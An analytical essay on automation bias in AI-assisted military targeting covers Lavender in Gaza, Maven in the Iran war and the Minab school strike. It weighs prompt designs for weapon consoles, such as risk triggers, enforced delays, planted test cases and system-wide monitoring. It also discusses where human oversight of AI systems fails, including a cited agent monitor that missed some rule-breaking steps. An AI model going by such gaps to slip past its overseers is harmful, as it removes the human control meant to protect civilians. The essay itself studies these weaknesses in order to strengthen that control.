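In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call cited six Israeli intelligence officers as saying that the military had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day, and contributing nothing except a "stamp of approval".

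*Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up article in +972 Magazine, reports that the officers knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that many checked only that the target was a man. That check is slightly more than reflexive approval, but it can't show whether a man belongs to an armed group.

The Israeli military disputes this account. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* quotes its statement that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say that the software's recommendations are only a preliminary step, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine them. Mimran says these reviewers sometimes reject the recommendations.

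Elliott, a war crimes researcher, notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second checks. He thinks both accounts could be accurate, with the military describing how the process is supposed to work and the officers describing what happened in the first weeks of the war. A former military lawyer who commented on his article objected that it relied on unnamed sources and that lawyers do not have to review every target file. Without the military's own records, the only evidence for the 20-second figure is testimony.

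Elliott also argues from the pace of the bombing. Israel said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty to review them. He finds it implausible that they could have reviewed so many properly. By his figures, however, each lawyer would have had nearly 17 minutes per target, which may be too little but is 50 times as long as 20 seconds.

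### Inattention or policy?

Short checks could mean that officers had stopped paying attention, or that their commanders did not require longer ones. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, favour the second explanation. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. Experts interviewed by +972 Magazine also blamed human decisions. Its military sources said that commanders had loosened the criteria for killing people in their homes and permitted more civilian deaths per strike.

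The arithmetic supports the policy explanation, because an army that considered longer checks worthwhile could have found the time for them. An officer who checks 50 targets a day for 20 seconds each spends 17 minutes on it. The officers said that Lavender had marked 37,000 people. A ten-minute check of each would have taken 100 analysts about eight working days. If 1 name in 10 was wrong and the longer check caught every error, the analysts would have found one error per 100 minutes of work.

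If the checks were short by design, a more noticeable prompt would have changed little, because an officer paying full attention would still have checked only the target's sex, as ordered. Officers may also have become habituated. An investigator could only tell by knowing whether their checks became shorter or less accurate over the weeks, and the published testimony doesn't include that.

### Up to 80 targets an hour

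The United States uses Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the system's AI models find possible targets in satellite images or drone video and mark them with a yellow box. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or other weapons available to strike it, and order the strike on the same screen.

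In 2024 the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson wrote about a US officer who could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with the Maven software, compared with 30 without it. The officer described agreeing with the software as a rapid "accept, accept, accept".

The speeds suggest reflexive approval but don't prove it on their own. The average time per target fell from two minutes to 45 seconds, but the officer may have saved that time on gathering evidence rather than checking it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If that was roughly true of this officer, 45 seconds with all the evidence on one screen could allow more scrutiny than two minutes spent mostly gathering it. Judging the approvals would also require knowing how often the officer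 refused a target and how often the approved targets were wrong.

Maven's early error rate gave officers good reason to refuse targets it nominated. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old, and they concern object recognition, not the final choice of targets. They also measure people and software separately, so they don't show how well an analyst does when checking Maven's labels.

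According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Manson worries that the process leading up to that decision has become so fast that people are gradually losing the ability to verify it.

### Maven in the Iran war

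The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

That is about 42 targets an hour on the first day and 14 an hour over the whole period. Neither rate is enough to work out how long anyone spent on an approval, because the military has not said how many people shared the work or how many targets it had approved before the war. If enough officers shared the work, each could have had plenty of time per target.

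O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that former officials think that the software largely did what its designers intended and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up. Their opinion is informed, but they published no measurements to support it.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The intended target appears to have been a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

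The school had once been part of the base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that satellite images from 2013 showed a single compound, while images from 2016 showed a fence and a separate entrance for the school. The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

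Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that their intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a Chinese summary of CNN's reporting, adds that analysts under time pressure first updated the most threatening mobile targets, such as aircraft, and left many lower-priority entries unchecked.

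Commanders therefore seem to have overridden a warning, but these sources describe a deliberate choice rather than a click made without reading. The warning applied to Iranian entries in general, so an officer couldn't tell from it which of them was a school. Commanders could only ignore it or delay the strikes until analysts had caught up.

This target was a building that could not move, so the strike could have been delayed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute to decide whether a missile was coming at them. A current image would probably have been enough, since pictures from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that initial imagery is "just the start" of checking a target and called the attack a failure of basic targeting standards.

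How much AI contributed is less clear. In March, US officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to ordinary human failings. In September, Bloomberg's sources inside the unpublished Pentagon review named overreliance on AI as one contributing factor, alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. According to Erfan's summary, Maven had helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. The US Central Command team responsible for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no official with that responsibility reviewed the site.

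Bloomberg also reported that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. If so, the error resembles a form of automation bias in which people take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir later added a function to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target.

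Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* goes further and argues that the strike shows target selection moving faster than people can validate it. The later reports of rushed vetting fit that argument, and speed can explain why nobody made a last check. But it can't explain why the database was wrong, because the outdated entry was years older than the war and several earlier reviews had missed it without that rush.

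The reports don't establish who approved the school as a target, how long that person looked at it or what the screen displayed. The claim that a human made the final decision is also partly an assumption. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports it as the belief of David Petraeus, a retired general, and notes that the inquiry was still unpublished in late October. This evidence doesn't justify citing Minab as a case of reflexive approval.

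### West Point cadets and bad advice

Investigators have not published records from real targeting, so the best direct evidence on how future officers treat a machine's recommendation comes from a survey experiment by Kahn and colleagues. They emailed 529 West Point cadets in May 2025, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit.

The task was to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet went through ten rounds:

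1. The cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and identify it.
2. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst. A description said either that this adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that these were still in progress.
3. The cadet kept the first answer or switched.

The researchers compared the cadets with people aged 25 or under who had attended university. These people came from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

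| | Cadets | Public sample |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice, according to the summary statistics | 14% | 23% |
| Switched after advice, according to the main analysis | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The paper doesn't explain why it gives two sets of switching rates. In both, cadets switched about 60 percent as often as the public. The last row is a better measure of automation bias, because the advice was sometimes right and switching was therefore not always an error. Cadets did clearly better on that measure, although their figure is based on only 20 cases in which a cadet switched to a wrong answer.

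The difference between the groups may reflect skill at the task rather than military training in the use of AI. In practice, the public sample scored barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers, while the cadets did fairly well. People who can't do a task have good reason to accept advice. Kahn and colleagues still found the difference after adjusting for practice scores, but a score from five rounds is a crude measure of skill.

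Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the description said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent) as when it said that testing was still in progress (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but they varied the accuracy of the advice at random, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right, and a cadet gained nothing by trusting the description. An officer who hears that a targeting system has passed its tests could be misled in the same way if those tests did not cover the conditions of the war.

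The experiment also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject correct advice from a machine. The rate was about 45 percent among both cadets and the public. The number of cases matches the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the correct advice and who had no reason to switch.

Several features of the design made errors easier to resist than they would be in a targeting cell:

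- About half of the recommendations were wrong. Rare errors are harder to catch, as the baggage experiments found, and this experiment had none.
- Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice. An officer who sees the word "hostile" first may never form an independent view.
- People could only accept or reject advice they had received. The researchers could not test whether someone would notice a problem when the software raised no alert, which is what reportedly went wrong at Minab.

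Above all, the cadets were new to both the task and the machine advising them, so a 12-minute survey can't show whether they would still look carefully after months of recommendations that were nearly all right. The two surveys were also three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed one.

### Can training withstand the volume?

Those who trust military judgment can cite the cadets' results and the higher stakes of real targeting. A student who installs a forbidden app in an experiment loses nothing, but an officer who approves the wrong building may kill children and face an inquiry. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour, because it brings the evidence together and lets people check the AI's labels. That is possible in principle, but CSIS measures only output, not errors. In its most striking comparison, about 20 people in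 an exercise matched the performance of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

The opposing view is that no amount of training helps once people have too little time. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, who fears that approval could become a formality as people come to rely on the machine's output. The Lavender testimony supports her fear, but not necessarily her explanation. The officers said they knew the system was often wrong, so they were not deferring to it in the belief that it was nearly perfect.

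High stakes also seem to offer less protection than one might hope. In Gaza and Iran, where the stakes were high, people still reportedly approved targets after very short checks or on intelligence they had been warned about. In both cases, superiors pressed for more targets. Training officers to be sceptical has limited use if their commander has decided to accept the risk. So even if the cadets' results are entirely correct, they are of little help in understanding either case.

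None of this shows whether attention fades during long runs of approvals. It could fade even in a well-run targeting cell with generous time limits, but nobody has published a study of one.

### Records that could settle it

A military that uses such software could answer the question from its own logs. Three kinds of record would be needed:

- **Time per approval**, together with what the officer opened on the screen. A fall over several weeks would suggest less checking, although officers also become faster as they gain skill.
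- **Refusal rates**, by officer and by hour of the shift, with a later judgment of whether each refusal was right.
- **Results for planted errors**, such as a clinic with an outdated label. A catch rate that declined over months would be the clearest sign that approvals were becoming reflexive.

Planted errors are a more practical measure here than on an air-defence console because officers review a high volume of targets. An officer who reviews 80 targets an hour for eight hours sees 640. If 1 in 100 is a planted error, the officer sees about 128 planted errors over 20 shifts. A catch rate of 50 percent would then have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, precise enough to detect a large decline within a few months.

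No military appears to publish such figures. Mimran says Israeli lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets, but gives no rate. US Central Command has let only a handful of officers see the interviews from the Minab investigation, according to Cohen, even though commanders still conducting strikes could have learned from them. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

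## Which prompt designs would hold up on a weapon console

No military appears to publish such records, so the case for any prompt design on a weapon console rests mostly on civilian experiments. Kahn and colleagues say that behavioural research on automation bias in military settings is limited, and their own experiment with cadets compared different advisers rather than different prompts. Every cadet identified the aircraft before seeing any advice, so the results can't show whether answering first helps.

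Six designs have at least some evidence behind them, and each would fail differently on a console.

| Design | Where it would help most | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Routine confirmations unrelated to firing | One approval covers several targets, including a wrong one |
| Risk-triggered prompt | Errors that show up in data the targeting software doesn't use | Operators assume that an unflagged target is safe |
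| Changing appearance | Software for reviewing targets, away from combat | The operator hits the wrong control under fire |
| Forced re-entry | Selection of the wrong track | The operator copies the display's error |
| Enforced delay | Planned strikes | The threat arrives first |
| Planted cases | Measuring catch rates in training | A false target leads to a real launch |

### Fewer prompts

The coding testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. On a console, the easiest prompts to remove are those unrelated to firing, such as acknowledgements of status messages. Removing consent prompts is a bigger change, because a weapon that selects and fires at some targets without an operator's approval is autonomous for those targets.

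A designer could instead group the prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends batch review, in which software completes a unit of work and then presents all of it at once. An operator might then approve or refuse a raid of 20 tracks together. If 2 percent of nominations are wrong and the errors are independent, a batch of 20 has about a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one error. Prompts that call for a refusal would no longer be rare, and an airliner might be easier to notice among 19 missiles.

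But the operator would have to search 20 tracks for the wrong one, and missing it would mean firing at it. The console would also need a quick way to remove one track without delaying the other 19.

### Prompts triggered by risk

Some proposals for military systems concentrate human attention on the riskiest decisions. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, calls for mandatory human checkpoints at "defined escalation thresholds" but doesn't specify the thresholds or report a test. Puscas describes research on interfaces that request help through messages such as "I need input" or "I do not know".

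To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and such a trigger flags 80 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the sound ones.

| | Prompt for every nomination | Prompt only for flagged nominations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 65 |
| Share of prompts that are wrong | 2% | 25% |
| Assumed catch rate | 15% | 60% |
| Wrong nominations stopped | 3 | 9.6 |
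| Wrong nominations that go ahead | 17 | 10.4 |

The assumed catch rates are close to those of the coding testers and of the people who supervised an assistant for a simulated day. Nobody knows whether a weapon crew would improve as much. If operators still caught only 15 percent of the wrong nominations they saw, they would stop 2.4 with the trigger, compared with 3 if they were prompted for everything. At a 60 percent catch rate, the trigger does better only if it flags more than 25 percent of the wrong nominations, because 20 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 3.

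The trigger in this example also misses four wrong nominations, so nobody sees them. The console could show a plain prompt for unflagged targets, but operators would probably take the missing flag to mean the target was safe to strike. Some US Central Command staff reportedly made a similar assumption when they expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

The trigger's data limits what it can detect. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that tracks where an AI agent's files come from. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 steps that broke the user's rules, and a reviewer who relied on it would not have learned of the rest. A trigger on the Patriot that used the same flight path as the classifier would probably also have mistaken the Tornado for a missile. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group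 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds that machine-learning models can produce wrong results with high confidence, and without warning, when conditions differ from their training data.

A useful trigger would therefore check things that the classifier does not use, such as whether the battery has all its IFF codes, whether the data link is working and how old a database entry is. Hossain and colleagues' monitor also returns a separate verdict, "unknown", when its records are incomplete. On the Patriot console, that verdict would have better described an aircraft that failed to answer a battery without a full set of codes. However, an enemy who jammed the data link could make every target "unknown" and again overwhelm the crew with prompts.

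A confidence score doesn't solve this. Puscas asks what an operator should do with an 87 percent probability that a target is legitimate, and whether the display should show it as 13 percent uncertainty instead. The operator would need to know how often targets with that score turn out not to be legitimate, and how much risk the commander accepts.

### A changing appearance

Changing the warning slowed the decline in students' catch rate in the phone experiment. But weapon crews drill so that they can find the right control without searching. If "approve" and "refuse" swapped places between prompts, an operator under fire could launch at a target they meant to refuse. Even a permanent change of layout causes trouble because, as Puscas notes, operators tend to carry over habits from the old interface.

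A designer could keep the controls fixed and vary only the look of the text. But colours on a military display often have a meaning, so an operator might mistake a red background that is just part of the rotation for a sign of danger.

Animating a consent prompt, for example by making it jiggle, would also be hard to reconcile with Cummings's advice, reported by Puscas, against graphics that make a weapon interface look like a video game. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that accountability could erode if software diminishes its users' sense of moral responsibility.

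A changing appearance is the weakest of the six designs for a firing prompt, though it might suit software that analysts use at a desk to review targets for hours.

### Re-entering the facts of the target

Forced re-entry worked better than a click for clinicians, who already knew whom they wanted to treat. On a console, it could catch a wrongly selected track if the operator had to enter the track number from another source, such as a commander's spoken order.

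To catch a misidentification, the console would have to require the operator to judge what the track is. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own view before they see the software's recommendation. An operator might see a track's speed, height, route and IFF status, choose "missile", "aircraft" or "unsure", and only then see the software's label. If the two differed, the console would hold the shot.

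Researchers call designs like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think before they accept an answer. Results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions, forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. It also cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which stricter forcing improved decisions but made the software less pleasant to use. On a console where 98 percent of nominations are sound, a tired operator could choose "missile" every time and almost never trigger a hold.

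Puscas also reports suggestions for keeping operators mentally engaged between decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre suggested having them search for defined objects and explore boundaries or anomalies. Another suggestion is to send them messages as reminders to check the system's status, but these could easily become more prompts to dismiss. Mica Endsley, an expert Puscas interviewed, says vigilance depends on giving people meaningful tasks. Searching for the nearest civil air route before an engagement would be more meaningful than acknowledging a message. UNIDIR itself recommends, more generally, that states discuss interfaces in detail and say more clearly what human control should require of them.

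A prompt can also help people judge a request by showing them the right evidence. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the file contains raw invoice data that the user had said not to share.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
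|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The rates in the top row correspond to a d′ of about 1.3 and those in the bottom row to about 1.8, so the fuller prompt seems to have made people better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones instead of just more suspicious. Most of the gain came from adding facts. Organising them around the consequence may have helped further, but it could also have had no effect.

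A warning about the Patriot battery's missing IFF codes would have been a prompt of this kind. The experiment had only 12 requests, half of them unsafe, so it can't show whether people would keep reading such prompts after hundreds of sound nominations. Also, 33 seconds would take up more than half the minute that the Tornado's attackers had.

### An enforced delay

The 2.5-second wait in emergency departments still seemed to reduce wrong-patient orders after two years. For weapons, ARI wants Congress to require a wait of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and a lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences that have almost no time to react, such as those that intercept rockets in flight.

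ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* explains the choice of five seconds partly with studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car. Drivers understood very little of the situation in less than about three seconds, and their understanding kept improving noticeably until about seven. For the upper limit, ARI cites research in which ten-second delays in position updates made combat identification worse. That research concerned out-of-date information, so it is weak evidence for how long an operator can safely study a live display. The driving studies are not a close match either, since a driver sees the road directly and an operator has to interpret symbols.

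A five-second minimum is also too short to have changed the best-known cases. ARI says that the operator who fired at the Tornado had less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute. ARI concedes that the minimum would not have solved the problem there. The reported 20-second checks in Gaza would have met it, as would the US officer's average of 45 seconds per target.

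The rule would need to specify what the operator can do during the wait. If the console accepts an approval immediately and holds the missile for the remaining seconds, the operator can cancel an accidental approval but has no reason to keep examining the target. If the console instead locks the "approve" button during the wait, the operator may simply wait with a finger on it. People in the digit experiment still made many wrongful presses after an enforced wait.

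How much a delay matters depends on the target. In five seconds, a missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second covers five kilometres, and a crew with 20 seconds to respond would lose a quarter of its time. A planned strike on a building can usually wait hours with little disadvantage, but a delay of only a few seconds wouldn't help. A better rule for planned strikes would hold the approval until the missing evidence arrives, such as a current image of the building at Minab, however long that takes.

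### Planted cases behind a real barrier

In the letter-search experiments, planting targets raised the catch rate modestly, but on a weapon console, approving a planted target could kill someone. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose deliberately impairing an AI system's advice to see whether its users notice. They consider this too dangerous in live military operations and would allow it only in a dedicated training environment. Training sessions could be long, to reproduce the strain of a real watch.

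The barrier has to make a real release physically impossible. A software label is too weak, as in 1979, when simulated missiles appeared on NORAD's live displays. A switch is also too weak, since a single order took the launchers off standby in the second Patriot shootdown. A training console with no connection to a launcher avoids both problems. But crews who know they are training may check more carefully than usual, so their catch rate would probably be higher than on a live console.

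Tests can be more realistic for planned strikes because approval can come hours before weapons are released. A separate office could add a false entry to a list under review and delete it afterwards, provided that the strike system could not accept the entry even if the office forgot to delete it.

The results would be imprecise in either setting. If an operator catches 15 of 30 planted cases, the measured rate is 50 percent, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Halving that margin takes 120 cases. Hunter and colleagues suggest planting an error in about one in a thousand of the AI-drafted emails that doctors check. At that rate, an operator would have to review 30,000 nominations to meet 30 planted ones. Trainers can plant errors more often, but then wrong targets would no longer be rare, and the catch rate would probably rise for that reason alone.

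Such drills are also unproven as a way to reduce over-reliance. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students but report no results. They warn that people might overcorrect and reject good advice, which on a console would mean refusing to fire at real threats. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also caution that employers could use this kind of monitoring to surveil their staff.

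### Watching the system instead of each target

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, rejects individual approval as the main safeguard. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, he describes soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van and must judge each van they see from cues such as its movements and timing. Santoro argues that engineers can build those cues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a person, and that a stressed operator is unlikely to do better than a model when the situation is too novel for it.

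He would have commanders decide in advance how to balance missed threats against civilian harm, and engineers build that balance into the system. Operators would then watch for signs of a wider failure, such as engagements drifting from the expected pattern, and intervene if they found one.

The Tornado case partly supports him. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and engineers could have corrected them before the war. Watching for system-wide faults might also have protected the jets that the Gettysburg fired at, because a failing IFF system affects every friendly aircraft.

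But Santoro's argument is about an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". People sometimes know more, as the strike group's lawyer did in the Gettysburg case and the officer's colleagues did in Hawaii. An operator who can call the aircraft carrier or request a new image may be able to correct an error that the model can't detect.

ARI objects to this kind of proposal, arguing that supervision turns into rubber-stamping when decisions come quickly. Annett and Giordano likewise call passive monitoring insufficient. Neither tested the claim, and one of ARI's main examples, the second Patriot shootdown, fits it poorly. The tactical director didn't realise that his order would launch a missile, so he was not approving the machine's choice. Research on vigilance gives a stronger reason to doubt the proposal, because people tend to miss rare events and a system-wide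 failure should be even rarer than a wrong target.

Drift is also hard to detect in small samples. Suppose the share of wrong nominations doubles from 2 to 4 percent, and an alarm sounds when at least 5 of the last 100 were wrong. About 5 percent of normal batches of 100 would set it off by chance, but only 37 percent of batches would set it off after the doubling. The alarm also depends on someone quickly finding out which nominations were wrong, which in a war may take days or never happen. A monitor could instead look for sudden changes in the number or location of targets, but the enemy's behaviour could cause those too.

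Monitoring and individual consent can work together. One person could watch the health of the sensors and data links while another examines each target for which independent evidence is available. Just Security describes control as a continuum of design, command and operator decisions, and warns against assuming that people have control at stages where they may not have it in practice. The person monitoring the system would therefore need a way to stop every launch at once.
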